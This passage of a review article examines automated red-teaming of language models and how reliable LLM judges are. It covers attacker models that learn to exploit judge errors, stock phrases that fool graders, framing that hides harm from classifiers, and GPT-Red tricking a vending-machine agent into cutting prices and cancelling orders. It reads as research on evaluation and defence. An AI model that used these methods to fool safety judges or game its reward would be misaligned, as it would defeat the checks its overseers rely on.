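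where s is the step size. With s = 1 and one false win, the odds rise by about 22%, and the share of attacks that use the phrasing goes from 8.3% to 10.0%. The next round will contain slightly more false wins, so the growth speeds up. If each round contains the phrasing in proportion to its current probability, the share develops as follows:

| Rounds of training | Attacks that use the phrasing |
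|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 12 | 83% |

The speed depends on the step size, which is arbitrary here, and a KL penalty like the one Liu and colleagues also used would slow the process. A random error that never recurs would do little lasting damage, but a repeatable judge error affects the update the same way as a real weakness in the target.

Once all 12 attacks in a group use the phrasing, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so Liu and colleagues leave such groups out of the update. The reward then stops reinforcing the phrasing but doesn't correct it.

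A false win also weakens the signal from real progress. Suppose one attack gets the target to cooperate partly and earns a reward of 0.4. If the other 11 attacks earn nothing, the partial success has an advantage of about 1.7. If one of those 11 is a false win with a reward of 1, that advantage falls to about 0.7, although the attack and the response are the same.

### Keeping invalid attempts out of the reward

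Liu and colleagues noticed in earlier tests that the reward could overstate the number of real breaks. Some apparent wins came from faults around the target, such as a guardrail that was offline or let everything through when it malfunctioned. They now give an empty response or an unreadable verdict a score of c = 1, so that it can't count as a win. They also exclude these cases from the update, since a system fault could otherwise teach the attacker to avoid a good attack.

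Another check applies when an attack must contain certain material. In one task, the attacker has to disguise a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, so that a detector misses it. The attacker could also get past the detector by leaving the number out or changing a digit, so the training program gives no credit unless the exact value is present.

A simple text match can reject valid disguises, so Liu and colleagues compared other ways to check for the value on 800 cases written by the attacker. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, performed best. It reported the value as present in 2.5% of the cases where it was absent, an error that rewards an invalid attack, and missed it in 3% of the cases where it was present, which withholds the reward from a valid attack. A system that converted the text to an image and read it back had error rates of 5%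 and 19%, respectively.

The break must also match the goal. An attack meant to elicit a cake recipe should get no credit if the target instead reveals somebody's phone number. Liu and colleagues give the judge the policy that the attack is meant to break, and they reject any break that the judge attributes to a different failure. This check relies on the judge's attribution, which can be wrong.

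*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) places a similar check earlier. If an attack is not similar enough to the request it was meant to pursue, its reward is zero regardless of the judge's score. This avoids sending irrelevant attacks to the target, but it assumes that if an attack keeps the original intent, the target's answer will too.

OpenAI applied such checks on a far larger scale when it trained an attacker called GPT-Red. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained the attacker against several target models that were learning to resist it at the same time. An attack that broke the rules received no reward. For example, the attacker could change the text of a web page that the target would read, but not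 the search tool that fetched it.

For attacks that seek unsafe answers, Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop the attacker from exploiting the grader. One rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or a similar change, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations unlike anything a user would plausibly write. The researchers considered their validity checks highly effective, but based this on qualitative inspection.

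### The 274 false wins

Even a strong judge that is given the attack's goal can count an attack as successful when it did not achieve that goal. The judge in Liu and colleagues' training runs was Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model. They searched its recorded verdicts for attacks it had counted as successful even though its own explanation suggested that the target's misbehaviour had little to do with the goal. They found 274 cases. One of the researchers read the goal, the success criterion and the response in each, and confirmed that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Given the same cases, Jev rejected 223 (81%).

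These numbers do not measure how often Opus was wrong overall, because the researchers picked cases where they suspected errors. They are also weak evidence of whether Jev would be a better judge, because all 274 cases were false and a judge that never credited any attack would have rejected every one.

On a larger sample of Opus's verdicts, Jev credited only two-thirds of the breaks that Opus had credited. The remaining third may include further mistakes by Opus and real breaks that Jev missed. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes too, so high agreement is not evidence that either is right.

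The 274 cases also don't show that the attacker had learned to exploit Opus, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Opus might have made the same mistakes about attacks from an untrained model. Showing exploitation would require evidence that training made the mistakes more common, or that the attacker had settled on whatever caused them.

### Attackers that settled on a judge's mistakes

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) describes an attacker that appears to have exploited its grader. The researchers trained a small model to attack a Llama 2 chat model, with a hate-speech classifier as the grader. The attacker learned to write requests for violence, often against groups that do not exist, and the target refused them. In four published examples, the hate-speech classifier gave these refusals toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard,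 a classifier built to judge the safety of conversations, gave them 0.02 or less. The refusals restated the violent requests, which may have misled the hate-speech classifier.

Two other training methods had the same problem. When the researchers used Llama Guard instead of the hate-speech classifier for the reward, the attacker produced prompts that drew harmful answers. They kept the classifier for two older models, GPT-2 and Dolly, and most of the published answers from those models really are offensive. An attacker has less to gain from a judge's errors when real failures are easy to produce.

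*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another attacker that scored highly through repetition. The repetition exploited a known bias of language models and revealed nothing about the defence under test.

A larger and more general judge does not necessarily prevent this. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from outside red-teaming. The researchers were training a model to answer reasoning questions, and used a 72-billion-parameter language model to compare each answer with a correct one. Early in one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and stayed that short. The model had stopped solving the problems and was producing stock phrases that only announced a solution, and the judge regularly marked these phrases as correct.

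Zhao and colleagues tried such phrases on other judges and found the weakness in several families of models. One phrase produced false positive rates of 60% to 90% in two large open models, and a single punctuation mark produced rates of up to 35% in GPT-4o. Asking the judges to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but training a judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings labelled as wrong brought its error rate on the tested phrases close to zero.

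### A study that found little exploitation

In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA published *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which reports no significant examples of reward hacking, their term for exploitation of the reward. They trained an attacker on 15 goals at once, including insults, threats and software product keys. For each goal, a language model wrote five yes-or-no questions, which a judge used to decide whether the target had misbehaved. The researchers suggested that the variety of prompts and judging criteria had prevented reward hacking.

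The researchers had seen more grader exploitation in earlier experiments, where each attacker had one goal and a simple detector supplied the reward. The malware detector only checked whether the answer contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which produced some code and earned the reward.

The difference may arise because an attacker gains most from exploiting a grader when a single trick works everywhere. Any request for code satisfied the malware detector, and the stock phrases in Zhao and colleagues' experiment worked on many different questions. An attacker that faces separate criteria for 15 goals would need either one trick that satisfies them all or a different trick for each. But Padmakumar and colleagues did not isolate this effect, because their two sets of experiments also differed in the goals and in the attacker's instructions.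 Any of these changes could have helped.

The success rates don't show whether the attacker exploited its judge. On the training goals, the rate rose from 34% before training to 85% after it, but a larger judge measured this using the same questions that had supplied the reward, so a badly written question would have misled both judges. On goals new to the attacker, fixed detectors measured a smaller rise, from 21% to 29%. The malware detector only checked for code, so it could count a success when a target refused the actual request but supplied related code, as some did.

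Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would have been better, but say that judging some of these answers takes expertise. They therefore base their finding of little exploitation mainly on reading samples, which is more likely to reveal a crude trick than a subtle one.

### Evidence that trained attacks are real

In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) tried more deliberately to rule out exploitation. Their method, DialTree, trains an attacker to hold conversations of up to five turns and explores several possible continuations at each turn. The reward is 1 if a safety classifier called HarmAug-Guard flags any of the target's answers, and 0 otherwise.

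In the researchers' tests, HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless requests in one collection and 27% in another. If it flagged harmless answers at the lower rate and its errors were independent, a harmless five-turn conversation would have a 31% chance of earning the reward.

Guo and colleagues therefore measured the final results with a different judge, GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o scored the answer 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, meaning it fully carried out the forbidden request. By this measure, the attacks succeeded 81.5% of the time on average across 12 models, including 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet, although the attacker had trained only against a very small Llama model. An attacker that had mainly learned the quirks of HarmAug-Guard would probably have done worse with another judge.

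Three of the researchers also rated 132 answers from 30 conversations. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.75 means they agreed on about 87% of answers.

This is good evidence that many of the attacks were real, but it leaves the exact success rate uncertain. The sample was small, the raters were not independent of the project, and kappa doesn't measure how often a score of 5 was wrong. A second judge can also be much less independent than it seems, because different judges can make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows this for missed harms, though not for false alarms. It reports 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed as safe. WildGuard, another classifier,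 also missed 16 of them, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15, when about three would be expected if the errors were independent.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) offers several kinds of evidence for a related claim, that its training really made a model safer. After training with one judge, the model improved on 8 of 11 measures scored by a judge from another model family. It also did better on benchmarks with predefined labels, which are less likely to share the training judge's errors.

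Transfer between targets is harder to interpret. In *Learning diverse attacks*, 98% of one attacker's prompts drew answers rated toxic from its own target, but none did so from nine of ten other models. The judge may have made an error specific to the first target's answers, or that target may have a real weakness that the nine lack. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks by an early version of GPT-Red often failed on other models, and concluded that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

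The success of some attacks can be checked without a judge. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red develop an attack on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then tried the attack on the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its objectives. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A single case doesn't give an error rate for the rest of GPT-Red's findings, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real system.

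The same study includes a small example of what happens as targets improve. The researchers replayed a collection of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, and the grader flagged only one as successful. They checked it by hand and found that the attack had failed.

### Testing whether errors grow during training

Lee and colleagues developed a way to tell, during training, whether a model is exploiting a judge or the judge is making ordinary errors. In their experiments, they trained a model to become safer, giving it a higher reward when a judge, Jev, rated its answers harmless. Exploitation would mean learning to give harmful answers that Jev rated safe. Two other judges scored the answers without affecting the reward, and the researchers compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

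They measured two things:

- The *gate-pass rate* is the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes as safe.
- The *passed-harm rate* is the number of those answers as a share of all answers to harmful requests.

If the model gives 100 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and Jev passes 10 of them, the gate-pass rate is 10% and the passed-harm rate is 1%. If the model later gives 20 harmful answers per 1,000 and Jev passes 5, the passed-harm rate has halved but the gate-pass rate has risen to 25%, because training reduced the harmful answers Jev catches faster than the ones it misses. The higher gate-pass rate looks like exploitation, but a rising passed-harm rate would be much stronger evidence that the model had moved towards Jev's mistakes.

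When the reward was Jev's probability, the passed-harm rate fell in all 11 runs according to the main reference judge, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. When the researchers converted the same probability to a pass or fail at 0.5, the passed-harm rate rose significantly in both runs. The form of the reward can therefore matter even if the judge stays the same. The reference judges also make errors, so Lee and colleagues had people check a sample of late answers as well.

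The same comparison would work for an attacker, with false wins in place of missed harm. People would label random samples from early and late in training and estimate false wins as a share of all attempts. Their share of flagged attacks could mislead, because it also rises as the target becomes more robust.

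## Automated judges compared with human labels

Researchers usually measure a judge's errors against human labels, and developers of safety judges normally collect some before release. Early judges did well against these labels. HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests from 2024, came with a classifier for scoring answers and a validation set of 596 answers, each labeled by three people. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) re-ran the classifier on this set and found it agreed with the majority label 90% of the time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 answers from another collection, half of them harmful, and two agreed with the human majority more than 90% of the time.

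An automated judge that agrees with human labels on one collection of answers may not agree with them on answers produced under attack, because an attack can make the target write quite differently.

### A change of style

Eiras and colleagues tested this in a simple way. They had a language model rewrite the 100 answers as bullet points, as formal news and as stories, without changing what the answers disclosed. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The judges' verdicts moved much more, especially for stories:

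| Judge | Accuracy, original answers | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | Harmless answers flagged, original | Harmless answers flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83% | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

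The sample had 50 harmful answers, so the HarmBench classifier's rise of 24 percentage points means it missed 12 more of them, and WildGuard's rise means it missed only five more. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. But many jailbreaks ask for fiction, and three of these four judges would make such jailbreaks look less effective than they are.

### The coin-flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint of March 2026 that also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested judges on the answers that attacks produce. The researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B. They used five methods, including Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, the two attacks from the first section that rely on a judge's scores. The other three were:

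- Direct prompting, which sends the unaltered request many times.
- GCG, which chooses its string of word fragments to make the target more likely to begin with an agreement.
- PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request again and again in response to the target's answers.

Most attempts ended in refusals, and labelling every answer would have used up the budget. The researchers screened the answers with StrongREJECT, a trained judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and sent only those scoring above 0.5 to people. The annotators rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired annotators for another 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed with 95%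 on whether the answer was harmful.

They then compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of attack and target, so random guessing would be right half the time. Three judges had overall accuracies of only 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy also depended on the target. On answers to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.

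Low accuracy can come from a badly placed cutoff. A judge might rank answers perfectly and still look useless if it gives nearly all of them scores above 0.5. The researchers ruled this out with a measure that needs no cutoff, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

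AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ × P(scores equal).

Suppose two harmful answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful answer scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on answers from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.64 for GCG to 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, which is too low for any cutoff to make it a useful judge.

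The judge's errors changed how the attacks ranked. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after the researchers adjusted for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting the attack as a success, because a single flag was weak evidence for Best-of-N that the target had failed.

The researchers also compared answers from different stages of the attacks. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat, and the judges did not become consistently more accurate. The researchers suspect that the attacks mainly break down refusal and do little to make the resulting answers more harmful. But at every stage, people saw only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the flat ratings can't show whether the attacks achieved their aim of making harmful answers more frequent as they went on.

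### What the filter did to the result

The same filter affects the main claim that judges do little better than a coin flip. Every harmless answer in the test had already misled a judge, and the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, had been removed. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 900 obvious refusals and 100 answers that StrongREJECT flags, half of them harmful. If another judge correctly judges 890 of the refusals and 55 of the flagged answers, its accuracy is 94.5% on all 1,000 attempts but 55% on the 100 that people would label. AUROC also falls, because the filter removes the pairs that are easiest to rank.

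Nor can the test show how much harm a judge misses overall. A harmful answer that StrongREJECT scored below 0.5 never reached an annotator.

The study is more informative about the narrower question of whether another judge can separate StrongREJECT's true flags from its false ones. People check red-teaming results with a held-out judge in the hope that it can do this, but the four judges in the study were nearly useless for it. If 22% of the flags are real and the checking judge is right 55% of the time on harmful and harmless answers alike, keeping only the flags it confirms raises precision from 22% to about 25%.

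The preprint contradicts itself about the 22% figure. It reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but it swaps the percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless one. The counts are probably right, since the preprint also says the number of answers falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5. In that case, about 78% of the StrongREJECT flags that people checked were false. If instead the percentages are right and the counts are mislabeled, only 22% were false, and the case against the judge is far weaker.

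The total number of labels also varies, with 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another. The two batches add up to 6,642, which matches the ICML abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

### Answers without the filter

Two later studies tested judges on answers that no judge had selected beforehand. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two existing collections with human labels. One has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88% of these answers, although it performed near chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The best judge, JADES, reached 92%. It splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each.

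The other collection, which is harder, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, excluding refusals, and 73 of them are real successes. JADES agreed with 95% of the human labels and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless answers. A simpler judge, which uses the prompt from the benchmark JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate, not far above the 78% it would have scored by flagging nothing. Only 55 of its 85 flags (64.7%) were right.

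Each collection came from the developers of one of the six judges, and the developers' idea of a successful jailbreak may have shaped the labels. JADES's developers built the collection with 400 answers, but JADES also did best on the other one, which they did not build. The results suggest that a judge with detailed criteria and a recent language model can do much better than chance, even without the easy refusals.

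In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the GCG attack on two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 520 harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers under written criteria and found only 48 real successes, 22 from Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 from Llama 3 (5.0%). The researchers then applied eight graders to the same answers: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different judge prompts.

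All eight rejected 918 answers and all eight accepted 10. They disagreed on only 112, about one in nine, but those 112 included 39 of the 48 successes. Attack success rates for the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader. Four of the graders made the following errors:

| Grader | Successes missed, of 48 | Other answers flagged, of 992 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
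| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 97.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 92.3% |

These graders all look similar and excellent when measured by accuracy. A grader that rejected every answer would score 95.4%, better than OpenAI Moderation, while finding nothing. A judge can therefore be over 90% accurate on everything an attack produces and close to chance on the answers that matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured accuracy only on those answers.

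The comparison between the two targets also depended on the grader. Human labels show almost no difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the HarmBench classifier put their failure rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. A developer who relied on a single grader could have picked either model as the safer one. But when Wan and colleagues compared GCG with a much stronger attack that alters the model itself, every grader ranked the stronger attack first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Judge errors of this size therefore matter mainly when the results being compared are close.

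### Errors and differences of definition

Some of these disagreements are plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation classifies the answer without the request, and it flagged 32 Llama 3 answers that look like refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

Other disagreements come from differences over what counts as harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were also misinformation, such as fake reviews. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with a tale about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, Llama Guard 3 flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody and did not flag it. The cutoff on a rating scale also affects the results. One GPT-4o prompt rated answers from 1 to 5, and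 its success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

A human label settles such cases only if the researchers have decided what they are measuring, and often they haven't. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. The labels in Wan and colleagues' own experiment come from one person, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. They describe these labels as one explicit reference point, not the truth.

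### Judges that agree and are wrong

A natural response to unreliable judges is to ask several and trust them when they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with a *concordance score*. If a fraction p of the judges calls an answer harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where a term with p or 1 − p equal to zero counts as zero. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. For several of the 100 requests the average was close to 1 although the judges were usually wrong. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear link with the human ratings either.

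The researchers also checked whether the judges made errors on the same answers. For each judge, they measured its accuracy on the answers that the other three had all got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, this would match the judge's overall accuracy. Three of the four judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59% but were right on only 17% to 30% of these answers. Some of this may reflect a shared tendency to label answers "harmful", which would make all four wrong on the same harmless answers. Whatever the cause, shared errors make one judge less useful for checking another.

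The researchers built *JudgeStressTest* from the hardest cases, 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. Developers can use it to look for a new judge's weaknesses, but a score on it is a poor measure of accuracy in ordinary use.

*ReliableBench*, their other dataset, instead keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges had been most accurate. This raises average accuracy from 57% to 70% (one caption gives the starting point as 53%). Part of the gain probably comes from the selection itself, because the judges will have been accurate on some requests by luck. Picking the best 41 would raise the average even if all 100 were equally hard to judge. The selection also changes what the benchmark tests. For example, propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence, and a benchmark that drops the propaganda requests can't show whether a model produces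 propaganda.

Agreement between graders was much more informative in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Llama Guard 3 missed only three of the labelled successes, so at most three of the 918 answers that all eight graders rejected were real successes. The 10 unanimous flags were proportionally less reliable. Only nine of the answers on which the graders agreed were labelled successes, so at least one of those flags was false. Agreement is good evidence when most answers are plain refusals that any grader can recognise, but it is much weaker once a search or filter has removed those refusals.

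### A language model as the reference

Human labels are expensive, so Erez and colleagues used a strong language model instead. They had found that the Garak scanner's own graders often disagreed with a language-model judge, but disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. So they gave GPT-5.2 the answers from the 22 unstable attack categories, without the other verdicts, and told it to work through several checks before reaching a verdict. Garak's graders, most of which match keywords or patterns, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of the answers, and a judge based on Grok 4.1 agreed on 89%.

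These figures depend on GPT-5.2's accuracy. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels, with ten false alarms and four misses. If it is wrong 7% of the time, the Grok judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 82%, if Grok shared all of GPT-5.2's mistakes, to 96%, if Grok was right every time GPT-5.2 was wrong. By the same reasoning, Garak's graders could be right on 65% to 79% of the answers. The language-model judge is more accurate across both ranges, although the gap could be as small as three points, and 200 labels leave some uncertainty about the 7%.

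The average combines categories with very different results. In the Misleading category, Garak's grader agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 2% of answers. Garak's grader did better than the Grok judge in four of the 22 categories, including Leak Replay, where it scored 88% and the Grok judge scored 79%. Replacing 17 of Garak's graders gave a higher overall accuracy than replacing all 22.

A majority vote among judges based on Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 scored 88.1%, slightly below Grok alone at 89.3%. Erez and colleagues attribute this to the two weaker judges outvoting the better one.

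### Judges that miss real harm

False alarms get most of the attention in this literature, but some judges have the opposite fault. Gao took the 596 HarmBench answers, 270 of them harmful according to the human majority, and compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models that had a short grading prompt. Gao reports precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), from which the number of flags follows:

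| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 18 | 3% |

The same answers yield a success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges but misses five out of six harmful answers, so high precision alone does not guarantee an accurate success rate. The comparison favours the HarmBench classifier, because its developers validated it on this set. Gao also did not tune the grading prompt, and a better one might have helped the small models considerably.

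A judge can also miss harmful text because of the text around it. When Gao added harmless framing to harmful answers that the general-purpose models had correctly flagged, at least one kind of framing reversed between 57% and 100% of the verdicts, compared with 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. However, when Eiras and colleagues added increasingly long harmless text after harmful answers, the share that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 94%. Framing can also mislead people. Two annotators checked 80 of Gao's altered answers, and in two cases one of them overlooked the harmful content because a refusal came first.

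These experiments show how a judge can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails on answers that attacks actually elicit. The best evidence on that comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), by the research group FAR.AI. Five of the group's red-teamers labelled 600 answers that Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave to requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough.

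The judge wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones (23.6%). Much of this pattern is probably because the judge flags an answer only if it passes three tests, so a harmful answer that fails any one of them is missed. The judge did worst in biology, where it missed 20 of 60 harmful answers, and best on cyberattacks, where it missed 5 of 44. The red-teamers were not specialists in these fields, so they could check whether an answer was specific and actionable but not whether it was correct.

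These are the rates after a second round of labelling. In the first round, the judge's verdicts differed from the human labels on 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled those answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the original label. They reversed 18 of the original labels, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. A review limited to disagreements can only raise agreement, because it leaves in place any mistake that the judge and the annotator share.

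The second round also exposed a problem with the human labels. The first annotators had recorded five successful attacks among 100 answers from GPT-5.5, none of which the judge had flagged. The final error rates imply that the reviewers reversed all five labels. Human annotators also produce false positives, and when a target almost never fails, their few positive labels can all be wrong.

### When errors raise the success rate and when they lower it

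False alarms push the measured success rate up and missed harm pushes it down. Let p be the true success rate per attempt, f the judge's false positive rate and m the share of real successes that it misses. The measured rate minus the true rate is

(1 − p) × f − p × m.

This is zero when p equals f / (f + m). If the target fails more often than that, the judge understates the success rate, and if it fails less often, the judge overstates it. The break-even point varies enormously:

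| Judge | Labelled answers from | False positive rate | Share of successes missed | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 16% | 3% | 86% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gao | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gao | 0.9% | 83% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 2.0% | 6% | 24% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 0.6% | 44% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with three scores | Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 24% | 9% |

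The HarmBench classifier would overstate nearly any success rate given its error rates on its own validation set, but would understate any rate above 1.4% given its error rates on Wan and colleagues' answers. Both pairs of error rates are correct, and they differ because the answers do. The validation set contains answers from many attacks and models, while nearly all of Wan and colleagues' answers were easy to reject, and many of the real successes were misinformation, which the classifier often failed to flag. Error rates measured on one set of answers can therefore be badly misleading for another, even with the same judge.

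The number of tries per request also matters. If a request counts as a success when any one of many answers is flagged, false alarms accumulate, as in the arithmetic of the first section. Misses matter much less, because a target that gives ten harmful answers will usually have at least one of them flagged. Long searches against strong targets therefore tend to produce inflated success rates. More tries don't help, however, with a kind of harm that the judge misses every time. An attacker that learns from the score makes this loss worse, because it gets no reward for finding such harm and will search for other kinds instead.

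Missed harm distorts results most in tests that require success on many different requests. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if the judge counts it as successful on at least 75% of 72 requests in one field. If the judge misses each success independently with a probability of 23.6%, a jailbreak that works on all 72 requests will fall short of that threshold about a third of the time. At the 33% miss rate for biology, it will fall short more than nine times in ten. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models, and the judge did miss similar shares of the successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The misses could still greatly reduce the absolute count, particularly in biology.

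## Answers that look harmful but are not

A target can eagerly agree to a harmful request and then give nothing that would help anyone do harm. Testers can define a successful attack to include or exclude such an answer, but judges often count it as a success even when the definition excludes it.

### Empty jailbreaks

One early paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safety training 43% of the time. The paper printed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and read the answers in full. Most were vague or incoherent, and the full answers about bombs contained nothing usable. In an *empty jailbreak* like this, the target doesn't refuse but gives the attacker no useful help.

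Souly and colleagues blamed graders that mainly check for a refusal. Their alternative was StrongREJECT, the judge that *A Coin Flip for Safety* later used to screen answers. It comes with 313 forbidden requests, chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes the target's answers easier to check. A language model decides whether the target refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

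(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bakery's chatbot has to keep the recipe for a spice cake secret, and a user asks for the recipe as part of a story. The judge might score four possible answers like this:

| Chatbot's answer | Refused | Specific | Convincing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't share that." | Yes | | | 0 |
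| "With pleasure! The secret is love." | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The full recipe | No | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A full recipe with the wrong spice | No | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The formula correctly gives the second answer a score of zero, although a keyword grader would count it as a success. But the formula can't tell the last two answers apart unless the judge knows the recipe, because a convincing answer can be wrong.

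Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and other automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers from four models to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than people did on average, and a GPT-4 judge with a simple harmfulness scale scored them 0.21 higher. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal-phrase search also tended to rank less effective attacks above more effective ones. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

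### Attacks that make the target less capable

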